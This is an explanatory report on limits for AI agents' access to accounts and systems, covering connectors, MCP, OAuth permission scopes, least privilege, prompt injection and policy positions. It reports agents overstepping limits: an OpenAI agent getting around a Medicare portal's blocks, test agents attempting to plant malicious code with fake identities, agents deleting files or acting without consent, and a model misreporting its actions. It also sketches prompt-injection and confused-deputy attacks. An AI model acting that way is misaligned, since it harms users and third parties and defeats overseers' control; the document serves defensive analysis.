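# Limits on what AI agents may connect to and do across digital systems

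## How an AI agent connects to other systems

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions in other systems to reach a goal a person has set. People use agents to answer email, keep calendars, fill in web forms and pay for things, and companies use them to update customer records and handle support requests. To do these tasks, an agent needs access to systems that other people built and run, usually through the account of the person it works for. Users, regulators and the companies whose services agents enter now face the practical question of how much access an agent should have and who should decide.

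There is no settled definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, lists common features, including some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used a stricter test for inclusion. A product had to work with little supervision, handle loosely worded tasks and be able to make changes in other systems. It also had to break a broad goal into parts, which in practice meant taking at least three actions in a row without step-by-step instructions.

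A chatbot produces text, and a wrong answer usually does harm only once a person acts on it. An agent's model also produces requests for action. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as searching the calendar, sending a message or opening a web page, with a description of each. The model replies with a structured request for one of them. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. Because that software makes the actual call, a developer can place a check there that does not depend on the model's judgement. The same chat window can offer both a chatbot and an agent, and Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate which of their requests will trigger real actions.

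Unlike a fixed script, an AI agent does not need its steps written in advance. An agent asked to arrange a dinner for four next week might check the user's calendar, email the three guests, book a table and pay the restaurant's deposit. A script could do this for one restaurant and guests who answer yes or no. It would fail if a guest replied that Thursday was impossible but Friday would work if the restaurant had a vegetarian menu. An agent can use that reply to search again and change the plan.

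An AI agent's flexibility makes its access hard to plan. An engineer can read a script, list every system it touches and grant access to only those. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with the conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance. An agent chooses tools as it works, bases later choices partly on what it reads, and may hand parts of the job to other agents. In practice, most of the agents that companies deploy fall between the two, combining fixed rules with some freedom.

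IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools, so restricting access shrinks it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed, and requiring a person's approval reduces it. The two can vary independently. For example, an agent may have access to a whole mailbox but have to ask before every step, or it may never have to ask but only be able to read a weather forecast.

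### Connectors, screens and whole devices

A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in another service through its programming interface, or API, the set of commands the service publishes for other software to use. A calendar service, for example, might offer one command that returns free and busy times and another that creates an event. The agent can use these commands within the permissions the user has granted, which the service records in a digital credential called an access token. A read-only connector lets the agent look up information in the service but not change anything.

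Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for how agents communicate with tools. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products they examined support it. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The study also found that a rising share of the tools take actions.

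The service at the other end of a connector can generally identify the credential being used, because it issued the credential, but it may have little other information. A static API key, in effect a password for software, works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. The key also doesn't show whether an AI model or a fixed program chose the action.

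Screen automation means operating an app as a person would, by reading its screen and imitating taps and typing. An agent can use it to book a table at the many restaurants that have a booking page but no API. As IMDA notes, such an agent can take any action that a person could take with a computer and a browser, without anyone having built a tool for the purpose. It can read whatever the page displays, which on a booking site may include past reservations and a saved address, and press any button that the signed-in user could press. Limits built into a service's API have no effect on the agent, because it doesn't go through the API.

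Whether a service can recognise a visiting agent depends mostly on the agent's developer. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 7 publish a stable user-agent string (the label a program sends to a website to identify itself) and the network addresses they use, so a site can check a visitor against the list. Six instead send a label like that of an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from residential or local addresses. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each web request, which a site can verify against a public key. For most of the other products, website operators have no documented way to check whether a visitor is the agent. These findings are based on public documentation up to the end of 2025, and the researchers did not test how the products behave.

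Broad access to the user's device gives an agent even more reach. Some agents run on the user's computer with permission to edit files and execute commands. Others operate a whole phone or desktop, a design more common among the Chinese products in the index. Such an agent can potentially see everything the device stores or displays, including documents, messages in every app, and one-time login codes as they arrive. It can also change or delete files and start other programs. Its requests to outside services look like the user's because they come from the user's machine, often in a session where the user has already signed in.

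Developers can limit what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, works in a hosted virtual computer with its own browser. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for 9 of the 30 products.

A single connection can use more than one of the three routes. MCP servers, which offer tools to an agent, often run with broad access to their host computer, according to research that Surapani and colleagues review. A calendar connector may therefore have narrow permissions on the calendar service but still be able to read the disk of the laptop it runs on. An assessment of an agent's access has to cover both the permissions granted by the service and the connector's access to the host computer.

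### Who is asking, and what they may do

Computer security distinguishes two checks on a request, authentication and authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability.

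An agent can use a valid login to do something the user did not authorise. When the dinner assistant submits a booking, the restaurant's system can confirm that the request carries the user's login, but not that the user wanted this table, at this price, on this evening. Screen automation makes the problem worse, because the service authenticates the person and has no separate identity for the agent to which it could give fewer rights. Surapani and colleagues add that a model's decision to call a tool should never count as authorisation. They propose treating the model's output as a request that another part of the system must permit or refuse.

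The usual starting point for deciding how much access an agent should have is the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the access its legitimate work needs. This limits the damage from any error or attack. Jerome Saltzer first worded the principle in 1974, and Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the design principles they set out a year later. It is difficult to apply to agents because the work, and therefore the necessary access, becomes clear only as the task unfolds.

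Least privilege also doesn't fully prevent the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks access to a resource induces a program that has legitimate access to use it for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and it would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission to change the file, although the user did not, and the compiler had no way to specify whose authority it was using.

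A tighter permission would have only partly helped Tymshare. If the compiler had been able to write only to its statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But Hardy notes that the statistics file needs protection too, and a user could still have named it as the destination for debugging output. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with a right that the user had supplied.

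The same fault appears in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries. In one scenario, an organisation lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access across the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

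A person can give an agent improper instructions without having an account. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Surapani and colleagues class the technique as a variant of the confused deputy, in which outside content leads the agent to misuse the user's authority. This makes an inbox especially problematic, because the agent needs permission to read it and any stranger can put text in it.

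The dinner assistant has to read the guests' replies, so limiting its access cannot rule out an attack through them. Someone who had taken over a guest's email account could add a line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement. The limits on access determine whether the assistant could find a bank statement and whether it could send one to a stranger. Built-in defences are so far a weak substitute for these limits. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 products document any defences against prompt injection, and that 2 of the 5 browser-based agents have documented vulnerabilities to it.

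### The access a dinner needs

The dinner requires only four kinds of access, but clicking a "connect your account" button can grant much more. Products differ in what they request, and the right-hand column below describes a familiar type of broad grant.

| Step | What the task needs | What a broad connection can grant |
|---|---|---|
| Check the calendar | Free and busy times for next week's evenings; the right to add one event | Every past and future event with its title, guests and notes; the right to change or delete any of them |
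| Email the guests | The right to write to three addresses and read the replies | The whole mailbox, including attachments; the right to write to anyone and to delete messages |
| Book a table | A search for free tables; one reservation in the user's name | The user's full booking history and profile; the right to make or cancel any reservation |
| Pay the deposit | One payment to one restaurant, up to an agreed sum | A saved card or account, for any payee the service accepts |

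The gap widens over time, because the task ends in a few days but the connection may stay open until someone remembers to remove it. Access beyond what an agent's current task needs is called over-privilege, and almost everything in the right-hand column fits that definition.

Organisations also grant agents overly broad permissions, even with better advice available. The Australian Signals Directorate observes that they often do this at the design stage, and it gives two examples similar to those in the table: a calendar bot that can read all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Broad access has a real benefit in convenience, which users notice immediately. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions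 only once, at launch.

Carelessness is only part of the explanation, because the access in the middle column is hard to grant even for someone who wants to. Surapani and colleagues give the example of email.send, an ordinary permission that lets software send mail but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. A user who grants only that permission gives the assistant less access than one who opens the whole mailbox, but the assistant can still email anyone.

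An AI agent with more access than it needs can do harm even without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) reported on an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. An assistant that could change only its own user's bookings could not have removed the other customer.

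## The arguments for and against connecting an agent to everything

A proposal to let AI agents connect to every digital system can mean three things. One person's agent could link to all of that person's accounts, so that the dinner assistant also reaches their bank, medical records and work files. One company's AI could link to the accounts of a whole population, for instance because the company builds it into a phone's operating system. Or public bodies and the operators of critical systems, such as hospitals and power networks, could let agents into their systems.

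Someone can consistently accept one of these and reject the others. A person who links all their accounts mainly puts their own money and data at risk, and can weigh that against the convenience. But their consent doesn't determine whether one company should have the same access to millions of phones, where a single fault or government order could affect all the owners at once. A tax office that lets agents into its systems exposes the records of people who have never used one.

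### The case for wide access

Most errands involve several apps, so an agent that can use all of them can do more. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, is a leading critic of agents' access to devices, but her own example shows why people want to grant it. Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025) reported her saying that an agent needs the user's calendar, credit card, web browser, contacts list and messaging apps to book a restaurant. A user who withholds any of these has to do that part of the job themselves.

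However, the booking needs only part of each service, and only for a short time. Usefulness is therefore a good reason to let an agent connect to many services, but a weak reason to give it full or permanent rights in each. Extra rights can also make a small misunderstanding expensive. In *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026) recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. An assistant allowed to search but not book could not have made that mistake.

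Personal freedom is another reason for wide access. People already let accountants and relatives act for them, and they could reasonably expect to be able to choose software to do the same. In October 2026, large financial institutions reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts. According to Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, the White House adviser David Sacks responded that customers had shared the data willingly and that the incidents were "in no way cyberattacks". Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, and the brokerage Schwab said it was blocking unauthorised ones.

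Freedom to choose an agent means less if people don't know what they have authorised. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* describes a Reuters investigation of Muse, Meta's AI agent. A Meta employee complained that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she did not recall giving it access to other apps. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. They found that Muse could retrieve Signal messages on Android phones and Macs using permissions users had granted during setup, though they could not reproduce this on an iPhone. Meta said that Muse reached other apps only through permissions users had explicitly granted, and that the AI had made things up in some of the employees' reports. Meta's first point and the employee's complaint could both be true, since a user can agree to share notifications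 without realising that they contain private messages.

Agents may matter most to people who find ordinary apps hard to use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists assistance among the benefits that grow with an agent's autonomy, and gives the example of an agent that helps a blind person navigate busy staircases. Vogel writes that help from an assistant can be "transformative" for people stretched by caregiving or a disability. An agent that can operate any app could also let people with disabilities use the many apps whose developers never made them accessible.

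The permissions that make this possible also expose the most. Accessibility settings let one program read and control the screen of another, and Muse used them to read Signal conversations on Macs. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* reports that Signal warned others can exploit these permissions "as a skeleton key". Signal wants operating systems to let apps restrict access by outside agents. That is hard to do without hurting the disabled people these settings exist for, because their assistive tools may themselves be general-purpose agents.

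Wide access could also help competition. If only the phone maker's assistant can work across every app, nobody else can offer a comparable one. Companies that refuse rival agents on security grounds may also have a commercial reason to keep them out. Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026) noted that Amazon was suing Perplexity over a shopping agent that Amazon said created privacy vulnerabilities, while Amazon was developing its own shopping agents. Competition law, which a later section covers, sometimes forces a platform to admit rivals.

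Whittaker thinks agents could harm competition between apps. In her example, an agent that makes a Spotify playlist to share with friends could gain access to the proprietary data behind Spotify's recommendations and advertising. Open access would then help companies that make agents at the expense of the companies whose apps the agents enter. It would also give a user's data to more companies, each of which could suffer a breach.

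### The case against wide access

If an agent has access to everything, an attacker who takes control of it does too, and the agent's mistakes can affect everything. Whittaker told Bloomberg in January 2026 that an agent with root access, meaning unrestricted control of a device, "can be hijacked". She was especially concerned about the context window, which holds the information the model is working with, because an agent gathers data there from many apps. Mitchell and colleagues give the simpler example of an agent that is linked to a bank account for shopping and could also drain it. Each new service also creates a possible path for data to move to and from every service the agent already uses.

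The damage from a breach depends on what the agent can do in each service. An agent that can only read ten calendars cannot empty a bank account. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers can contain most kinds of agent by controlling the code they can run, for instance by blocking communication with third parties. The risk of a breach is therefore mainly a reason to narrow an agent's permissions. It is a reason not to connect the agent at all if its permissions can't be narrowed, as when it works through the screen and can do whatever its user can.

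Whittaker's best-known objection is that agents remove the protection that normally stops one phone app from reading another's data, which she calls "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. Signal's end-to-end encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone but the sender and recipient while it travels. But the recipient's phone must decrypt the message to display it, and an agent with access to the screen or notifications can read it there. Muse obtained Signal messages this way, without breaking the encryption or accessing Signal's servers.

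Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* describes how Signal introduced its own defences in November 2026. The app blocks screenshots on iPhones with iOS 27, and on Android it hides its contents when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Neither measure stops an agent from reading files already on the device, and Signal has no reliable way to block screenshots on Macs. Whittaker called agents in operating systems "an existential threat to Signal". Signal wants the makers of the main operating systems to give every app a publicly documented way to refuse access to AI agents.

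Technical protection and user controls could meet part of this objection. Confidential computing protects data while a computer processes it, so an assistant could use messages with less risk of exposing them. Signal replies that AI providers would still decide how much privacy people get. Apple lets users exclude individual apps from its Siri AI assistant. According to Realtid's *Signal stänger ute Siri och Gemini*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed that setting in October but found Google's equivalent controls hard to understand. Signal wants app developers, as well as users, to have this choice. A developer's refusal would protect users who never look at their settings, but it could override the wishes of those who want an agent to read their messages.

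A user also cannot consent for the people they correspond with. Engadget points out that blocking screenshots on your own phone does nothing if the person you are writing to has turned the protection off. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media could publish intimate information about others without their consent. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* counters that anyone you write to could always share your messages, so the risk is old, although AI amplifies it.

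That reply is fair when a friend decides to pass on a message. It is less convincing when an agent reads every conversation on the friend's phone, because the friend may not know and so can't decide to prevent it. So even when an agent serves only one person, that person's permission doesn't fully justify its access.

Other objections apply mainly when one company's AI serves a whole population. Copies of one model can share a fault and act on it together, whereas human assistants make different mistakes at different times. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI says the models were running under reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels. If millions of people's agents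 ran on one model, a shared fault could affect their accounts at the same time.

When agents share a model, a developer can also repair a fault in all of them at once, whereas nobody can correct a bad habit in every human assistant at once. Meta, for example, quickly patched a flaw in Muse's Mac app after the security researcher Patrick Wardle exposed it in September 2026. But someone has to notice the fault first. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. The record covers only incidents that became public, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it suggests that a fault could spread widely before anyone repaired it.

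Wide access could also concentrate power in a few companies. Whittaker predicted in a June 2026 interview, summarised in Punto Informatico's *I chatbot non sono amici e gli agenti AI sono backdoor*, that people would be unable to avoid agents once operating systems included them, and that Apple, Google and Microsoft alone would make the decisions. Udbhav Tiwari, who works on strategy at Signal, told Politico that governments could monitor people by asking these companies for the data their agents had collected, according to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*. Governments would then not need to break encryption or install spyware. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's claims.

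Supporters of open access can answer that keeping other agents out would make this concentration worse. The operating system's maker already controls the screen, the notifications and the files, so a ban on outside agents would leave its own assistant without competitors. Letting rivals in would weaken that company's position but would not limit what any of them could collect or hand over to a government. A limit on collection would need to apply to the company's own assistant as well as to its rivals.

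Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face make the broader argument that risks to people grow as users cede control. They describe five levels of system. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. They compare the benefits and risks at each level for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. They base this assessment on earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and did not measure harm directly.

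Mitchell and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion than their paper's title may suggest. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Many agents already write and run code, often in a sandbox, so whether the objection applies to them depends on their constraints. The paper is also mainly about autonomy, and an agent with little autonomy could still connect to every account its user has. Autonomy and access are related, though, because Mitchell and colleagues say that broader system access and reduced human oversight both conflict with safety. They also consider the view that full autonomy could help people understand human intelligence or solve global problems such as hunger, but respond that people should keep some control even over a system capable of that.

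### Whether agents keep to their task

Many arguments for wide access rely on the assumption that an agent will do only what its user asked. If that were true, access the agent didn't need would do little harm unless an attacker gained control of it. Several incidents in 2026 cast doubt on this assumption, although most happened in tests under conditions that differ from those of commercial products.

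In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the events using government documents. The agent was researching medical spending and first tried, but failed, to get non-public data from another agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around the blocks.

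This was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* says the episode happened during model training and evaluation, so it can't show how often a released product would do the same. But the portal was a real government system, and the task was ordinary research, not a hacking exercise. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around could cause similar trouble in any job that involves looking things up.

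Such an episode can also easily go unnoticed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that without this notice the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Even if such behaviour is very rare, it can affect many organisations when there are billions of runs, and the same would be true of agents that served a whole population.

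The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers a smaller set of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

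Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so these counts don't give reliable failure rates. They do suggest that the choice of model matters as well as its permissions.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour. Neither model is sold in that configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI has not determined how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people. The test is therefore evidence of what capable models can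 do with safeguards off, rather than of what users should expect from ordinary products.

AISI had given the agents in its test internet access so they could download tools, and they used it for another purpose without breaking out of their sandbox. A list of permitted download sites might have prevented much of this, and AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests. In the Australian case, the portal had refused the agent, so protection depended on the portal's own security.

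OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026, but shelved the release after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation or on reporting what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

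GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to users, so the decision can also count as a safeguard that worked. But the reason for the failure is relevant to every agent on the market. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up easily, but training for persistence may also make an agent more likely to overstep.

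Reports about released products describe less dramatic failures. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, records complaints from multiple developers that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and databases without authorisation. Another investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, said that Instinct had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. These are individual reports, and nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one that didn't. Together with the tests, though, they show that a user can't rely on an agent's restraint to make it safe to give the agent access it doesn't need.

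### Four policy positions

Under a policy of open by default, an agent may go wherever its user may go unless someone has a good reason to stop it. Sacks's view of agents in bank accounts comes close to this, and the arguments from freedom, accessibility and competition all support it. Signal's request is also compatible with it, because Whittaker asks for apps to be able to opt out, although her language can sound like a call for a ban. The policy is most persuasive for one person's agent and that person's own accounts, but even then it relies on people understanding what they have allowed, which the Muse tests give reason to doubt. Because it applies to each account separately, it also doesn't limit how many people's accounts a single company can reach.

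A closed-by-default rule keeps an agent out until the system's owner has approved it. Dimon's refusal to admit unvetted agents is an example. AISI adopted a similar rule for its own tests after the July incident, and its staff must now justify internet access each time. This approach suits systems where a mistake would hurt people who had no say, which includes most public services. The drawback is greater for consumer apps, because a company that approves agents can favour its own.

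A middle position is to sort access into tiers by sensitivity. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send from it. She wants safeguards before an assistant spends money, shares sensitive data or changes who can access an account. Tiers would preserve much of the usefulness of wide access. They also fit the evidence better than a single rule, since most of the harm in these incidents came from agents changing, sending or deleting things.

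The tiers can be difficult to assign because they have to reflect how secure a system is and what an agent could change there, as well as what data it holds. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics for researchers, and Albanese described it as "non-sensitive", so a scheme that looked only at the data would have put it among the most open systems. That would have been reasonable for patients' privacy, but the portal was outdated, and the agent got into files that the public was not supposed to see.

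The strictest position excludes agents from some systems altogether. Mitchell and colleagues would rule out fully autonomous agents everywhere. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and only human cross-checking revealed the error. Whittaker wants engineers to formally verify some components, which means proving mathematically that they behave as specified, before anyone integrates agents into military operations or government infrastructure. She says this would take a long time, so her condition amounts to excluding agents from those systems for now. Some official guidance, covered later, also advises keeping agents out of certain systems.

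Excluding agents is easiest to defend where an error could kill people or be impossible to undo. But a rule alone won't keep them out. The Medicare portal had already refused OpenAI's agent, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, partly because other people might send agents to break in on purpose. A hospital that bans agents from its patient records still needs technical barriers to stop agents whose operators ignore the ban or have lost control of them.

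## Permission scopes: how a service grants part of an account

A permission scope is a named, limited set of operations that a service allows a piece of software to perform on a user's account. Google Calendar, for instance, has one scope for seeing when a user is free and another for seeing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can reach. The service defines the scopes, so it decides how finely anyone can divide access to an account. If no scope matches a task, the user has to grant a broader one or do without the agent for that task.

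Many large services grant scopes through OAuth, an open standard that lets software use an account on another service without learning the user's password.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose the dinner assistant needs to check a Google calendar for the first time. It opens Google's sign-in page in the user's browser, with a request that identifies the assistant and lists the requested scopes. The user signs in on Google's own page, so the assistant never handles the password. Google then shows a consent screen with the assistant's name and a short description of each scope.

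If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges directly with Google for an access token. Under OAuth 2.1, the newer version of the standard, the assistant must also present a secret it generated before sending the user to Google. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without that secret.

The assistant then attaches the access token to every request it sends to the calendar service, which checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scopes cover the operation. With only the free/busy scope, the assistant could find out whether the user is free on Thursday evening but would get an error if it tried to delete an event. Because the service makes this check, the limit applies even when the model has misunderstood the task or followed instructions that an attacker planted in an email.

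Access tokens expire after a short time, which limits how long a thief could use one. So that the user doesn't have to sign in again, the service may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token without showing the user anything. An agent's access can therefore continue after its original access token expires.

### What the Model Context Protocol adds

An agent that connects to hundreds of services can't know in advance how each one issues tokens. The current rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), *Authorization* (2026), standardise how it finds out. When the agent's software contacts an MCP server without a token, the server refuses the request and points to a document that identifies where to get one. The refusal should also list the scopes the request needs. The OAuth steps then follow as usual.

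Support for these rules is optional, and they cover only servers that the agent reaches over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A connector that runs on the user's machine and communicates directly with the agent's software gets its credentials from that machine instead.

Where the rules apply, they tie each token to one server. The agent's software must name the server when it asks for the token, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. Otherwise, a dishonest restaurant connector could use the token it received from the agent to try to access the user's calendar.

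The rules are less strict about how much access an agent requests. If the server's refusal doesn't list any scopes, the agent's software should request every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that general-purpose software usually lacks the knowledge to choose among a service's scopes, so the service and the user choose at the consent stage. The published list should contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use. The same document lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and when a server does this, the agent requests all of them.

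According to the guidance, an attacker who finds one of these broad tokens in a log file can use it on files and databases unrelated to the original task. Revoking the token then interrupts all of the agent's work on that server, so its owner may hesitate to revoke it.

An agent can also start with narrow access and request more later. When it attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should return an "insufficient_scope" error listing the scopes required, and the agent's software can then ask the user for a larger grant. The dinner assistant could begin with access to free/busy times and request the right to add an event only after the guests had settled on a date. The new request should include all the earlier scopes so that the agent keeps the permissions it needs for other work. This process only adds access, so withdrawing it when a task ends requires the separate methods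 covered in the next section.

The July 2026 version of MCP mostly tightened existing checks, such as confirming which system issued a response. Writing for the foundation that now hosts the protocol, Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the changes introduce no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. An MCP agent's access can therefore be no narrower than the scopes the service behind the connector offers.

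A valid scope also doesn't show that the user still wants the action. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a company's production database, using a scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the deletion goes ahead. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software and so has an interest in the problem, argues that MCP gives the server no standard way to require that a person is still present. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a way for a tool to pause and request confirmation, but the answer comes back through the agent's own software, so it is weaker proof than a fresh sign-in with the service.

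### The dinner in Google's scopes

In its documentation, Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. The table below applies that advice to the calendar and email steps of the dinner.

| What the dinner needs | A narrow Google scope for it | What the scope also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Free and busy times for next week's evenings | calendar.freebusy | Free and busy times for any other date |
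| One new event | calendar.events.owned | Seeing, changing and deleting every event on calendars the user owns |
| Messages to three guests | gmail.send | Messages to anyone, with any content |
| The guests' replies | gmail.readonly | Reading every message in the mailbox |

The scope in the first row is close to what the task needs. An assistant with calendar.freebusy can see that the user is busy on Tuesday at seven, but not that the appointment is with a divorce lawyer. Commercial products already work this way. The scheduling service Cronofy offers a free/busy connection that requests only the user's basic identity, list of calendars, and free and busy times.

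Adding the event is harder, because the scope that lets an assistant write to the user's own calendar also lets it read and delete existing events. A reply in *Scope issue Calendar API*, a thread on a Google Cloud community forum, suggests combining the free/busy scope with permission to view the list of calendars and with calendar.app.created, which lets an app write to a separate calendar of its own. The app then can't read the contents of the user's events, but the dinner goes in an extra calendar instead of the user's own.

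Email has no similar solution. Gmail separates sending from reading, so an assistant that only sends invitations doesn't need to see the inbox. But this assistant has to read three people's replies, and permission to read messages covers the whole mailbox. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents' permissions, counts 17 scopes for the 37 operations in Google Calendar's API but only 10 for the 79 in Gmail's.

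A longer list of such scopes would still not be enough, because each scope in the table covers a type of operation on a type of data, and Google defined it before the user planned the dinner. Limits such as "only this thread", "only these three guests" and "only until Friday" depend on details that the user supplies later, and these scopes cannot include those details. The two Gmail scopes together would therefore permit the bank-statement theft described earlier.

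Google has some scopes that apply to a single item. For example, calendar.addons.current.event.read lets an add-on inside Google Calendar view the event that the user has open. The user selects the event by opening it, so Google doesn't need to know in advance which one it will be. That works for a tool people use while they have the event open, but it is of little help to an agent working in the background.

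### Requests that name one action

*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can carry the missing details. It adds a field called authorization_details to the request for access. Moore (2026), in a newsletter also titled *RFC 9396*, explains that this field contains structured data, whereas an ordinary scope is a plain text label. His example is a request to authorise a payment of exactly $123.50 to a specific bank, which is difficult to express with scopes. The user approves those details, and the service can then refuse a payment of $124 or one to a different bank.

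For the dinner, one entry could permit messages to three named addresses, another reading a single thread, and a third creating one event on Friday evening. With those limits, the assistant could not open the bank statement, whatever instructions a guest's email contained.

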